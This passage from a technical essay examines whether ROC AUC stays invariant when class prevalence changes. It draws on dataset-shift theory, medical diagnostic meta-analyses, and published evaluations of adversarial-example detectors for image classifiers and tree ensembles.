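| Only B grows | 100 | 300 | 0.763 |

The invariance result holds in the first row because both kinds of fraudster grow at the same rate. In the other rows, the detector's performance on each kind is unchanged, but the average across them is different. As long as these are the only two kinds and neither changes its behaviour, the overall AUC will stay between 0.70 and 0.95, so an operator can predict future performance better from the two separate figures than from the average. If legitimate users also fall into subgroups, the AUC is an average over every pairing of a fraudulent subgroup with a legitimate one, weighted by how often each pairing occurs.

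Adversarial examples also come in kinds, since attackers can choose among methods, and the same formula applies to them.

### Common ground and the remaining disagreement

Little of the dispute is about theory. Both sides hold that the ROC curve stays the same when the class ratio changes if the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Fawcett and Flach accept that this distribution may change in both of Webb and Ting's cases, and they endorse the advice to test the assumption in practice.

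Webb and Ting differ from Fawcett and Flach over what a researcher should presume before testing. In Fawcett and Flach's account, Webb and Ting want nobody to assume invariance without a reason. Fawcett and Flach want critics of a common assumption to answer three questions: how often it fails in practice, what happens when it does, and what researchers should do instead. They admit that the first two may be hard to answer. The third matters to them because researchers have little reason to give up a method until someone offers a better one. Fawcett and Flach consider ROC graphs superior to accuracy and to precision-recall graphs, despite Webb and Ting's caveats.

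The questions are fair, but they also apply to defenders of the assumption. Fawcett and Flach give plausible examples of Y → X domains but no data on how often the class-conditional distributions stay fixed in any of them. They say outright that nobody can state which type of domain ought to be more common in machine-learning research.

Fawcett and Flach also defend ROC graphs with an argument that they say holds in both types of domain. Often nobody knows the class ratio until a classifier is in use, but a researcher has to pick a ratio to collect data. An ROC graph displays performance over the whole range of possible ratios and error costs, which is a real advantage over reporting accuracy at one arbitrary ratio. However, Fawcett and Flach stipulate that the class-conditional probabilities are "unknown but fixed". In the golf problem these probabilities change when the weather improves,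 so the defence works better for an unknown ratio than for a changing one.

### Causal direction and types of shift

Later work on changes between training data and deployment data adopted the distinction between the two types of domain. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) organises its whole taxonomy around it. For Y → X problems, the paper defines prior probability shift, an older name for label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) lists "target shift" as another synonym. For X → Y problems, the 2012 paper defines covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each class given the input stays the same. Better golfing weather is an example, because the golfer's rule for deciding whether to play stays the same.

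Machine-learning researchers also distinguish causal learning, which predicts an effect from its causes, from anticausal learning, which predicts a cause from its effects. Predicting golf from the weather is causal, and diagnosing an infection from a fever is anticausal. The terms go back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), looking back on this research, says that many classifiers seemed to be solving anticausal problems. If that is right, it favours Fawcett and Flach, but the paper reports an impression rather than a count.

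Causal direction makes one kind of shift more plausible than the other, but the invariance proof does not depend on it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls label shift a reasonable assumption when we believe that the class causes the inputs. But pure label shift can also occur in an X → Y domain, as it did when the researcher discarded half of the days without golf, and a Y → X domain can undergo other kinds of shift, as it did when the phone company's mix of fraudsters changed.

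People can also disagree about whether a problem is X → Y or Y → X. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit-card fraud as a typical X → Y problem, on the grounds that a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Fawcett and Flach class mobile-phone fraud as Y → X, on the grounds that fraudsters and legitimate users behave differently. The two problems are closely alike, and each description is reasonable. In such cases, the label is not enough to tell whether the ROC curve will stay the same when prevalence changes. It is more useful to ask what would make fraud more common and whether that would also change how fraudulent accounts look.

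Unlabelled data cannot settle the matter either. Tasche (2023) explains that class proportions in new data cannot be uniquely estimated without further assumptions, because different joint distributions of inputs and classes can have the same distribution of inputs. He adds, citing Fawcett and Flach, that researchers often use causal reasoning to choose between label shift and covariate shift.

The golf problem shows how wrongly assuming that TPR and FPR stay fixed can distort a prevalence estimate. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses their invariance under label shift to estimate a new prevalence from a classifier's outputs alone. Under the original conditions, the weather-based classifier has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 1/3. If these rates stay fixed, it should predict golf on a share π + (1 − π)/3 of all days at prevalence π. When the weather improves,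 it predicts golf on 80% of days, which gives an estimate of 0.70. When the golfer gets more free time instead, it still predicts golf on 50% of days, which gives an estimate of 0.25. The true prevalence is 0.40 in both cases, and the classifier's outputs don't show that the assumption has failed.

Labelled data can help tell the two apart. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, compares the AUC with calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If only the causes change between two settings, an anticausal model keeps its AUC but loses its calibration, while a well-calibrated causal model keeps its calibration but will usually have a different AUC. If both stay the same, the two settings probably hardly differ, so the test shows little about the model's robustness.

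In a simulation, van Amsterdam gives the diagnostic model one measurement that averages 1 in sick people and 0 in healthy people, with the same spread in both groups. Prevalence is 0.2 in screening, 1/3 in general practice and 0.5 in hospital, but the implied AUC is 0.76 in all three. The prognostic model uses a measurement that determines each person's risk, and the distribution of risks differs from place to place. The AUC calculated from the stated distributions is about 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in hospital. General practice and hospital both have a prevalence of one third in the prognostic case, but the AUC is lower in hospital because the patients there have more similar risks and are harder to rank.

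The features and the class may also share a common cause, with neither causing the other. For example, yellow fingers can help to predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If the number of smokers changes, van Amsterdam's analysis guarantees neither a stable AUC nor stable calibration.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have tested the assumption more widely than machine-learning researchers have, because many groups evaluate the same diagnostic test in places where the prevalence of the disease differs. Doctors call the TPR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity. Standard teaching treats both as properties of the test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* tells readers to regard them as stable "for all intents and purposes", but adds in parentheses that, in practice, study design and the population can make them vary with prevalence.

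*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses that found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in eight of them. The review covered 416 studies of many different tests, at prevalences from 0.1% to 98%. It excluded case-control studies, in which researchers set the proportion of sick people. In all eight meta-analyses with a significant association, specificity was lower where the disease was more common, and in two of them sensitivity was also higher. On average, specificity fell by between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. Some of the meta-analyses contained as few as ten studies, so the absence of a significant association in the other 15 is weak evidence that there was none.

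A larger analysis a decade later covered 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence to the quarter with the lowest. At high prevalence, the odds that a test would detect a true case were 1.47 times as large, and the odds that it would correctly clear a healthy person were 0.47 times as large. A test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at low prevalence would therefore have a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 81% at high prevalence.

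Neither analysis shows that prevalence itself alters a test's accuracy, and the researchers did not claim that it does. Their main proposed explanation is the spectrum of patients. A specialist clinic sees more disease than a general practice, and the disease is more advanced and easier to detect. Its healthy patients are harder to clear, because their doctors referred them when something looked wrong. *The spectrum effect* gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. Among people with systolic blood pressure between 100 and 140, a positive result was 17 times as likely in those with the disease as in those without it. Among people with higher blood pressure, it was 3.8 times as likely. As in the problem of subclasses, a clinic whose patients had a different mix of blood pressures would get different accuracy from the same test.

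Spectrum effects can also resemble the golf example. Doctors diagnose some conditions by whether a continuous quantity, such as blood glucose, exceeds a cut-off. If glucose rises across a population, more people have diabetes, and a larger share of them are well above the cut-off, where a test rarely misses them. A larger share of people without diabetes are just below it, where false alarms are likely. Diagnosis is the usual example of a Y → X domain, but it can contain an X → Y component when an observable quantity defines the class.

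Other explanations concern how people run the studies. Someone reading a scan may be quicker to call it positive when disease is common. The reference standard, the method used to determine who has the disease, may also be wrong in some cases, and these errors distort the estimates by different amounts at different prevalences.

Readers' expectations matter here because sensitivity and specificity can change without a change in AUC. Both analyses found that where sensitivity and specificity both changed with prevalence, one rose and the other fell. Lowering the threshold on an unchanged ROC curve also raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. In one of the 23 meta-analyses, on CT scans for pulmonary embolism, estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% between the lowest and highest prevalence, while specificity fell from 97% to 58%. If the scores of sick and healthy people both follow bell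 curves of equal width, these results correspond to AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.94, so a change of threshold could account for nearly all of the difference. The same calculation for the 80% and 90% test above gives a drop from 0.93 to 0.91. The medical studies are therefore strong evidence against carrying a fixed TPR and FPR from one setting to another, but weaker evidence about the AUC.

Direct comparisons of AUC are less common. *Accuracy of Xpert Clostridium difficile assay for the diagnosis of Clostridium difficile*, a meta-analysis of a test for a bacterial infection of the gut, reports an AUC of 0.99 for six studies with a prevalence below 15% and 0.98 for sixteen studies with a higher prevalence. This fits Fawcett and Flach's account of infections, although the AUC of such an accurate test has little room to vary.

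van Amsterdam also compared the AUCs of cardiovascular prediction models in their original studies with their AUCs in later ones. As the causal analysis predicts, prognostic models showed more variation than diagnostic ones. But of 1,170 later studies, only 16 concerned diagnostic models, and there were just 11 such models, so the comparison says little about how stable an anticausal model's AUC usually is.

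Fawcett and Flach's third question is what to do instead. The medical literature has a practical answer that keeps ROC analysis, which is to report accuracy separately for each clinical setting or degree of severity. A doctor can then use the results from the patients who most resemble their own.

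## How attacks can change AUC along with prevalence

Many definitions of an adversarial example make the label depend on more than the attacker's decision to attack. If the label depended only on that decision, which comes before the attacker produces the altered input, adversarial detection would seem to be a Y → X domain, in which the class determines what the input looks like. A rise in attacks would then resemble Fawcett and Flach's epidemic and leave the AUC unchanged.

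### What makes an input adversarial

Devos and colleagues, for example, count an altered input as adversarial only if it changes the model's prediction. The label therefore depends partly on the attacker's decision, which helps to cause the input (Y → X), and partly on whether the prediction changes, which depends on both the input and the model (X → Y).

Carlini and Wagner set the same requirement in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They call an input natural only if someone created it without hostile intent, so a failed attack is neither natural nor adversarial.

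The same altered image can be adversarial for one model and a failed attempt for another. In *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2025) altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and tested them on two classifiers. They computed the alterations on the same stand-in network for both. The attack succeeded 89% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 3.5% of the time against an adversarially trained one, meaning one trained on attacked images. The two sets of images overlapped heavily but were not identical, because Han and colleagues attacked only pictures that the target had classified correctly.

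The number of adversarial examples is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If attackers make twice as many attempts, using the same methods on similar inputs against the same model, the number of adversarial examples doubles and their distribution stays the same. This is label shift, so the AUC of a detector that scores each input separately does not change. If the success rate rises instead, because attackers make larger alterations or the operator installs a weaker model, the number of adversarial examples also rises, but their scores may be different.

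Results from Han and colleagues show how much difference this can make. They ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that improves its alteration over several steps, and limited the change in any pixel value to either 1 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detectors they tested included feature squeezing, which compares the model's prediction for an image with its predictions for simplified copies, and a version of DiffPure, which uses an image-generating network to remove noise.

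| Limit on the change to each pixel value | Successes per 1,000 attempts | AUC of feature squeezing | AUC of DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 0.838 | 0.889 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 0.568 | 0.978 |

If attackers made the same number of attempts but raised the limit from 1 to 8, they would produce 2.6 times as many adversarial examples. The AUC of feature squeezing would fall by 0.27, and that of DiffPure would rise by 0.09. Han and colleagues attribute the fall to squeezing changing the model's predictions less for strongly attacked images than for normal ones.

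### The attack mix

The weighted average for two kinds of fraudster extends to any number of attack methods. If wₖ is the share of adversarial examples that come from attack k, and Aₖ is the detector's AUC against that attack alone, then

AUC = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + w_KA_K.

The shares wₖ are the attack mix. They describe the composition of the adversarial class and do not depend on its size, so prevalence does not appear in the formula.

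Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.98 against attack A and 0.70 against attack B. Here is its overall AUC for two mixes at two prevalences:

| Clean inputs | Adversarial examples from A | Adversarial examples from B | Prevalence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | 800 | 200 | 1% | 0.924 |
| 9,000 | 800 | 200 | 10% | 0.924 |
| 99,000 | 200 | 800 | 1% | 0.756 |
| 9,000 | 200 | 800 | 10% | 0.756 |

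Changing the prevalence alone does not affect the AUC. But if prevalence rose from 1% to 10% because many attackers took up attack B, the stream could move from the first row to the last, and the AUC would fall from 0.924 to 0.756. An operator who plotted AUC against prevalence would find a strong relationship, even though the change in the mix of attacks caused the entire drop.

The whole ROC curve averages in the same way. The clean inputs are the same for every attack, so the FPR at any given threshold is too. The TPR at that threshold is the average of the attacks' separate TPRs, weighted by each attack's share of the adversarial examples.

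Under the two conditions for invariance, changing the class ratio cannot change which of two detectors has the higher AUC, but changing the mix of attacks can. Han and colleagues tested feature squeezing and another detector, EPS-AD, on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change that just crosses the model's decision boundary, feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.954 and EPS-AD 0.555. Against PGD with the limit of 8, feature squeezing had 0.245 and EPS-AD 0.999. When the two attacks are mixed, EPS-AD has the higher AUC only if PGD supplies more than about 35% of the adversarial examples.

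Han and colleagues average each detector's AUC over ten attack settings, which gives 0.761 for feature squeezing and 0.858 for EPS-AD. By the formula, each average is the AUC for a stream in which every setting supplies a tenth of the adversarial examples. Equal weighting is a reasonable default for comparing detectors, but real attackers have no reason to use the settings equally often.

A detector that performs about equally well against every attack avoids the problem. Han and colleagues propose one such detector, PID, which runs a second model with a different design and scores each input by one minus that model's confidence in the first model's label. PID's AUC on ImageNet stayed between 0.978 and 0.989 across the ten settings, so no mixture of these settings could move its overall AUC outside that range.

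### Different kinds of clean input

Clean inputs can also vary in kind, as the legitimate phone users did. If vⱼ is the share of clean inputs of kind j, and Aₖⱼ is the AUC for distinguishing attack k from that kind, the overall AUC is the sum of wₖ × vⱼ × Aₖⱼ over all combinations of k and j.

One distinction that matters for Han and colleagues' detector is whether the protected model labels a clean input correctly. When it makes a mistake, the second model will often disagree with it, and the input will get a high score although nobody has tampered with it. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model labelled 74.2% of test images correctly, and PID had an average AUC of 0.993 when protecting it. Suppose that this AUC applies to clean images that the model labels correctly and that PID cannot tell the rest from adversarial examples, which gives an AUC of 0.5 for them. With every clean image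 included, the overall AUC would be

0.742 × 0.993 + 0.258 × 0.5 = 0.866.

The calculation is only an illustration. In real traffic, an operator cannot remove the misclassified images without knowing the correct labels. If users started sending harder pictures, the share of misclassified images would rise and the AUC would probably fall, even if the attacks stayed the same. An operator might still welcome some false positives on these images, since they stop the system from acting on wrong predictions.

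### Attack strength and the ambiguity score

Changing the strength of a single attack can be enough to reverse a detector's ranking of adversarial and clean inputs. Devos and colleagues found a clear case when they tested a simple score called ambiguity on tree ensembles with two output classes. If the model gives one class probability p, the ambiguity score is

1 − |2p − 1|.

It is 1 when p is ½ and falls to 0 as the model becomes certain of either class. The idea is that an adversarial example should leave the model unsure.

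For each test they altered 500 correctly classified inputs in three ways. One set contained the closest adversarial examples, for which no smaller change would alter the prediction. The other two sets allowed changes of up to two times and five times the median change in the closest set. On the phoneme dataset, which has five features and about 5,400 examples, the median change for one kind of ensemble was 3.2% of a feature's range, so the largest change allowed was 16%.

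The score equals twice the probability that the model gives to the class it did not choose. The mean scores reported for phoneme therefore translate directly into average confidence:

| Inputs | Mean ambiguity score | Model's average confidence in its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.017 | 99.15% |
| Closest adversarial examples | 0.68 | 66% |
| Changes up to five times the median | 0.008 | 99.6% |

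The smallest successful change moves an input just across the boundary between the classes, where the model is unsure. A larger change can move the input well past the boundary, where the model is confident but wrong. On the phoneme dataset, the larger changes made the model more confident than it was on normal inputs, so normal inputs tended to get higher ambiguity scores and the AUC fell below 0.5.

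Reversing the score would raise the AUC above 0.5 for the large changes but push it below 0.5 for the closest adversarial examples, which ambiguity detects well. The overall AUC would still depend on how many attackers used each size of change. An attacker has some reason to choose a larger change if nobody is likely to notice it, because the model will give the wrong answer with more confidence.

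On two of the eight datasets, ambiguity still detected most adversarial examples at every size of change when the ensemble was one of two types of random forest. Two general-purpose anomaly detectors, by contrast, did poorly in most settings but improved against the largest changes on phoneme and two other datasets with few features, because those inputs lay far from the training data. The score that Devos and colleagues propose was stable across all three sizes.

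### Failed attempts

A failed attack is neither an adversarial example nor a clean input. A researcher can leave it out, count it as a positive, or count it as a negative. Counting failed attacks as negatives makes the FPR depend on how common attacks are.

Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and the detector flags 5% of clean inputs and 95% of attempts, whether or not they succeed. If 200 of 10,000 inputs are attempts, the negatives are 9,800 clean inputs and 100 failed attempts. The detector flags 490 of the clean inputs and 95 of the failed attempts, so the FPR is 585/9,900, or 0.059. If 5,000 are attempts, the detector flags 250 of the 5,000 clean inputs and 2,375 of the 2,500 failed attempts, so the FPR is 0.35.

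The AUC changes too. Assume that it is 0.99 when only clean inputs count as negatives, and that successful and failed attempts have the same distribution of scores. A successful attempt then outscores a failed one half of the time, and the overall AUC is an average of 0.99 and 0.5, weighted by the numbers of clean inputs and failures:

| Attempts among 10,000 inputs | Successes | Clean inputs | Failures | TPR | FPR | AUC |
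|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 9,800 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.059 | 0.985 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 9,000 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.097 | 0.964 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.827 |

The attackers, the clean inputs and the detector behave the same way in every row. The AUC falls because failed attacks make up a growing share of the negatives. Most of these extra false positives are not false alarms in the ordinary sense, since an operator would usually want to know about a failed attack.

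Researchers commonly leave out failed attacks. Kherchouche, Fezza and Hamidouche (2021), in *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, tested their detector on equal numbers of attacked and benign images, and kept only images for which the attack had succeeded, together with their originals. Images on which the attack failed are therefore missing from both the clean and the adversarial class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also drop failed attacks, whereas Osakabe and colleagues keep them as positives.

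Judging by their results, Han and colleagues almost certainly left out failed attacks too. PGD with a limit of 1 succeeded in only 4.9% of attempts against their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, yet PID had an AUC of 0.999. When an attempt fails, the protected model keeps the correct label and the second model usually agrees, so the score is low, much like a clean image's. If they had counted failures as positives, about 95% of the positives would have scored roughly like clean images, and the AUC for the same detector and images would have been close to 0.52 instead of 0.999.

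Which attempts should count as positives depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to prevent wrong predictions, the successful attempts are the natural positives. Kherchouche and colleagues also mention another use, where an online service provider identifies malicious clients and rejects their inputs. There, every attempt is a positive, successful or not. Counting every attempt makes the problem more purely Y → X, but the success rate then becomes one of the weights in the mixture formula, so the AUC can still change when the success rate does.

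### Attackers who know about the detector

The mixture formula can predict the AUC for a new mix of attacks only if the AUC against each attack stays the same. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for inputs that change the model's prediction and get low scores from the detector. These inputs amount to a new kind of attack, so the AUC may fall below the lowest value the defender measured.

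In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered attackers who did not know a detector was present, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew how the defender had built it but did not have the trained detector.

Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the detectors' designers had. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against it than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know about them. One detector detected 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks, but the best version Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% from the stronger attack, with an FPR of 28%. The group test by Grosse and colleagues did not detect the stronger attack even in a set of 10,000 images.

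Another detector scored images by how closely they resembled the training images of the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, it scored 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than their originals. This result suggests that the detector's AUC was below 0.5, although AUC compares each adversarial example with a random clean input rather than with its original.

None of the ten detectors withstood an attacker with full knowledge. The other detector by Grosse and colleagues, the classifier with an extra output class, caught 98.5% of adversarial examples on handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger on average. The most resistant detector randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether its predictions stayed consistent. Evading it on CIFAR-10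 images required alterations about five times larger, but people still could not see them.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers had found no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. Some apparent differences came from the dataset. For example, the border pixels of the handwritten digits are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them. A detector can use that difference until an attacker leaves the border pixels unchanged.

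Researchers continued to find large drops. Five years later, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues noted in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that many evaluations of detectors still used attacks that ignored the detector. They proposed testing whether an attack can find an adversarial example in a modified version of the defence where one is certain to exist. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test.

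One of the thirteen was a detector that nobody had independently re-evaluated. Its designers had reported 99% robust accuracy against an attack that targeted only the classifier, meaning roughly that the attack failed on 99% of inputs. Zimmermann and colleagues used an attack that took the detector into account and reduced robust accuracy to below 12% at an FPR of 5%.

Han and colleagues tested their own detector against an attacker who knew both of its models, with the following effect on AUC:

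| Images | Training of the protected model | AUC against ordinary PGD | AUC against the informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.581 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.997 | 0.872 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.793 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 0.962 | 0.860 |

The detector's AUC barely depended on the mix of the ten ordinary settings, but it falls by up to 0.40 against an attacker who adapts to the detector. Han and colleagues point out that this attacker is idealised, since few real ones would know everything about the system. Their results also suggest that combining a detector with an adversarially trained model limits the damage. But they report only one form of informed attack, with one setting, and the history of earlier detectors suggests that a stronger attack could lower these figures further.

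An informed attacker may also do serious damage without lowering the AUC much. Suppose an operator sets the threshold for an FPR of 5%, and the attacker brings every adversarial example's score to just below that threshold. The detector catches none of them, but each one scores higher than almost 95% of clean inputs, so the AUC is about 0.95.

### Changes in distribution and changes in prevalence

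In all these cases, any change in AUC comes from a change in the score distributions, not from prevalence itself. A new attack mix, a larger alteration or an informed attacker changes the distribution of scores among the positives. If failed attempts count as negatives, an increase in attacks changes the distribution among the negatives. This is consistent with the proof that AUC does not depend on prevalence, which assumes that both distributions stay fixed.

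An operator who finds more examples of a familiar attack does not need to measure the AUC again if nothing else has changed. But if the new examples come from a different attack method, the old AUC may no longer apply, even if the total number of attacks has not changed.

But an AUC measured in a quiet period may not hold during a surge, because the same cause can change both prevalence and the attack mix. An attacker who discovers a way past the detector has a reason to use it more often, and others may copy it. Prevalence then rises because the adversarial examples have become harder to detect. Replacing the protected model can also change both the number of successful attacks and the scores the detector gives them.

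The experiments above measure how much the AUC can change when the attacks change. They do not follow real attacks over time, so they do not show how often a rise in prevalence comes with a change in the mix of attacks, or whether the AUC then usually rises or falls. Prevalence could just as well increase because unskilled attackers are running an old method that the detector catches easily, in which case the AUC would rise.

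## What a stable AUC across test ratios shows

An experiment can also change the class ratio without changing the attacks. Devos and colleagues did this in an appendix to their 2022 paper, citing Webb and Ting. They varied the number of clean inputs per adversarial example from 1 to 10 and found their detector's AUC "relatively stable". The invariance proof predicts this for any detector that scores inputs separately, so the experiment mainly checks the code and whether the test sets were large enough.

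### The OC-score

Devos and colleagues call their detector's score the OC-score, short for output configuration, the list of leaves that an input reaches in the ensemble's trees. The number of trees in which two inputs reach different leaves is the Hamming distance between their configurations. If the model gives input x the label ŷ, then

OC-score(x) = the smallest Hamming distance between x and any r in R(ŷ),

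where R(ŷ) is a reference set containing the correctly classified training examples with label ŷ.

The score relies on most configurations never occurring in the training data. On a California housing dataset with eight features and 20,600 examples, an ensemble of six trees, each at most five levels deep, has 62,248 possible configurations, and an ensemble of eight such trees has 385,214.

To check that attacks reach unusual configurations, Devos and colleagues compared adversarial and random changes to the same 100 inputs. Both kinds altered the same number of features by the same maximum amount. The adversarial changes generally moved inputs to different leaves in many more trees. The gap was smaller on datasets with few features, where a random change is more likely to affect a feature that many trees use.

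The score is a whole number between zero and the number of trees, so an adversarial example and a clean input can easily tie.

### The experiment

Devos and colleagues used eight datasets with two classes each:

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Trees in each ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 5,400 | 20 |
| spambase | 57 | 4,600 | 20 |
| covtype | 54 | 581,000 | 80 |
| higgs | 33 | 250,000 | 100 |
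| ijcnn1 | 22 | 142,000 | 50 |
| mnist2v4 | 784 | 13,800 | 50 |
| fmnist2v4 | 784 | 14,000 | 50 |
| webspam | 254 | 350,000 | 50 |

The two datasets with 784 features contain small images, one of handwritten 2s and 4s and the other of pullovers and coats. The researchers trained three types of tree ensemble on every dataset. XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, a random forest trains its trees independently, and GROOT is a random forest with a splitting rule designed to resist adversarial examples.

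They divided each dataset into five folds and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. The ratio experiment reused the adversarial examples from their main experiment. For normal-to-adversarial ratios from 1 to 5, they combined 500 adversarial examples with 500, 1,000, 1,500, 2,000 or 2,500 normal inputs. For ratios from 6 to 10, they used fewer adversarial examples. The lowest prevalence they tried was 1/11, or about 9%, with 250 adversarial examples and 2,500 normal inputs.

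They say they repeated this five times for each fold, each time with a different model, reference set and adversarial examples. This could mean 25 runs or only five, since moving to another fold already changes all three. They report a stable AUC on all eight datasets and for all three ensemble types.

The sampling is unclear for the two smallest datasets. A fold of phoneme contains about 1,080 examples and a fold of spambase about 920, but six of the ten ratios require at least 2,000 normal inputs. Devos and colleagues do not explain where the additional inputs came from. Drawing the same inputs more than once would not change the expected AUC, but the repeats would add no information.

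### Why stability was the expected result

Suppose the detector's AUC is A when we compare every adversarial example in one pool with every clean input in another. If we draw a test set at random from the two pools, each adversarial-clean pair in it is equally likely to be any pair from the pools, so the detector has probability A of ordering it correctly. The expected share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore also A, however many pairs the test set contains.

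Devos and colleagues drew both classes at random in this way. The model and reference set changed between repeats but not within a test set. Changing the ratio could therefore change how noisy the measured AUC was, but not its expected value.

Webb and Ting were concerned that the inputs within a class may change when the class becomes more common. In this experiment, the adversarial examples came from the same source at a ratio of 10 to 1 as at 1 to 1, so the result does not address that concern. Devos and colleagues present the experiment as an addition "for completeness" and draw no conclusion about the wider dispute.

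The other detectors in the study would also have had stable AUCs across test ratios. Ambiguity, for example, scores each input separately by how unsure the model is, so its expected AUC would not have changed with the ratio. Yet on phoneme its AUC fell below 0.5 when the attacks used larger changes, so a detector with a stable AUC across class ratios can still fail badly when the attack changes.

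The lowest prevalence in the range, 9%, is far above what many operators would expect, but this matters less because the proof covers lower values as long as its conditions hold. Testing a prevalence of one in a thousand directly, with 500 adversarial examples, would require 499,500 clean inputs, more than four times as many as even a fold of covtype contains.

*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) is a revised version of the work. Its main text omits the ratio experiment and the reference to Webb and Ting, and all its test sets have 2,000 adversarial examples and 2,000 normal inputs. The revision replaces phoneme and spambase with two larger datasets and uses four attack methods instead of one. We learn more from these changes about how the detector would perform in use than we would from testing further class ratios.

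A more recent experiment by Zhou and colleagues varied the share of adversarial inputs and found large effects. But their detectors judge whole batches of inputs, so the proof that AUC does not depend on class prevalence does not apply to the adversarial share within a batch.

### How much the AUC varies by chance

An AUC from a finite test set varies with the inputs drawn. Hanley and McNeil gave a quick approximation for its standard error, the typical size of this variation. For nₐ adversarial examples, nₙ clean inputs and an AUC of A,

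SE² = [A(1 − A) + (nₐ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (nₙ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nₐnₙ).

Q₁ is the chance that two random adversarial examples both outscore the same clean input, and Q₂ is the chance that one adversarial example outscores two random clean inputs. If the two comparisons were independent, both chances would be A². They are usually higher, because almost every adversarial example outscores a clean input with a low score. Without estimates of Q₁ and Q₂ from the scores, the approximation uses Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions.

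At an AUC of 0.95, Q₁ is 0.9048, Q₂ is 0.9256 and A² is 0.9025. The standard errors for the ten test sets are:

| Clean inputs | Adversarial examples | Ratio | Prevalence | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 50% | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 33% | 0.0070 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 3 | 25% | 0.0069 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 20% | 0.0069 |
| 2,500 | 500 | 5 | 17% | 0.0069 |
| 2,400 | 400 | 6 | 14% | 0.0077 |
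| 2,100 | 300 | 7 | 12.5% | 0.0088 |
| 2,400 | 300 | 8 | 11% | 0.0088 |
| 1,800 | 200 | 9 | 10% | 0.0108 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 10 | 9% | 0.0097 |

Adding 2,000 clean inputs to the balanced test set barely reduces the error, while removing adversarial examples raises it. The error is larger at a ratio of 9 than at a ratio of 10 because the test set with a ratio of 9 has only 200 adversarial examples.

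If the test sets at ratios of 1 and 10 were independent, the difference between their AUCs would have a standard error of about 0.012, so a gap of 0.02 in a single run would be unremarkable. Averaging over five independent runs would cut the standard error by more than half. The plotted lines could be smoother still, because the test sets at the first five ratios may share the same 500 adversarial examples and therefore the sampling error those examples introduce.

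With 2,500 clean inputs and only three adversarial examples, a prevalence of about 0.12%, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.09. If two of the three outscore every clean input and the third outscores half of them, the AUC is 0.83. If all three outscore every clean input, the AUC is 1. A researcher who discarded adversarial examples to simulate a low attack rate could easily mistake this variation for an effect of prevalence.

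Adding more clean inputs would not reduce the standard error much. By the same formula, a standard error of 0.01 at an AUC of 0.95 requires at least about 230 adversarial examples, no matter how many clean inputs there are. Since the expected AUC is the same at every ratio, there is no reason to discard clean inputs.

Hanley and McNeil's formula can overstate the error at high AUCs. Beam simulated test sets of 10,000 inputs at 1% prevalence, with scores that followed bell curves of equal width. At a true AUC of 0.95, 95% of the simulated values fell between 0.929 and 0.967, whereas the formula implies a range from 0.92 to 0.98. At a true AUC of 0.65, the two ranges were nearly the same. The statistics program Stata offers the formula as an option, but defaults to a later method by DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, which estimates the error directly from the scores.

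AUC also varies for reasons other than the choice of test set. In the 2023 version, the OC-score's AUC for GROOT ensembles on one dataset averaged 0.87, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across the five folds. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.006 for a test set of that size. The rest of the variation probably comes from differences between the five ensembles and between the adversarial examples made for them.

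### What an unstable AUC would have meant

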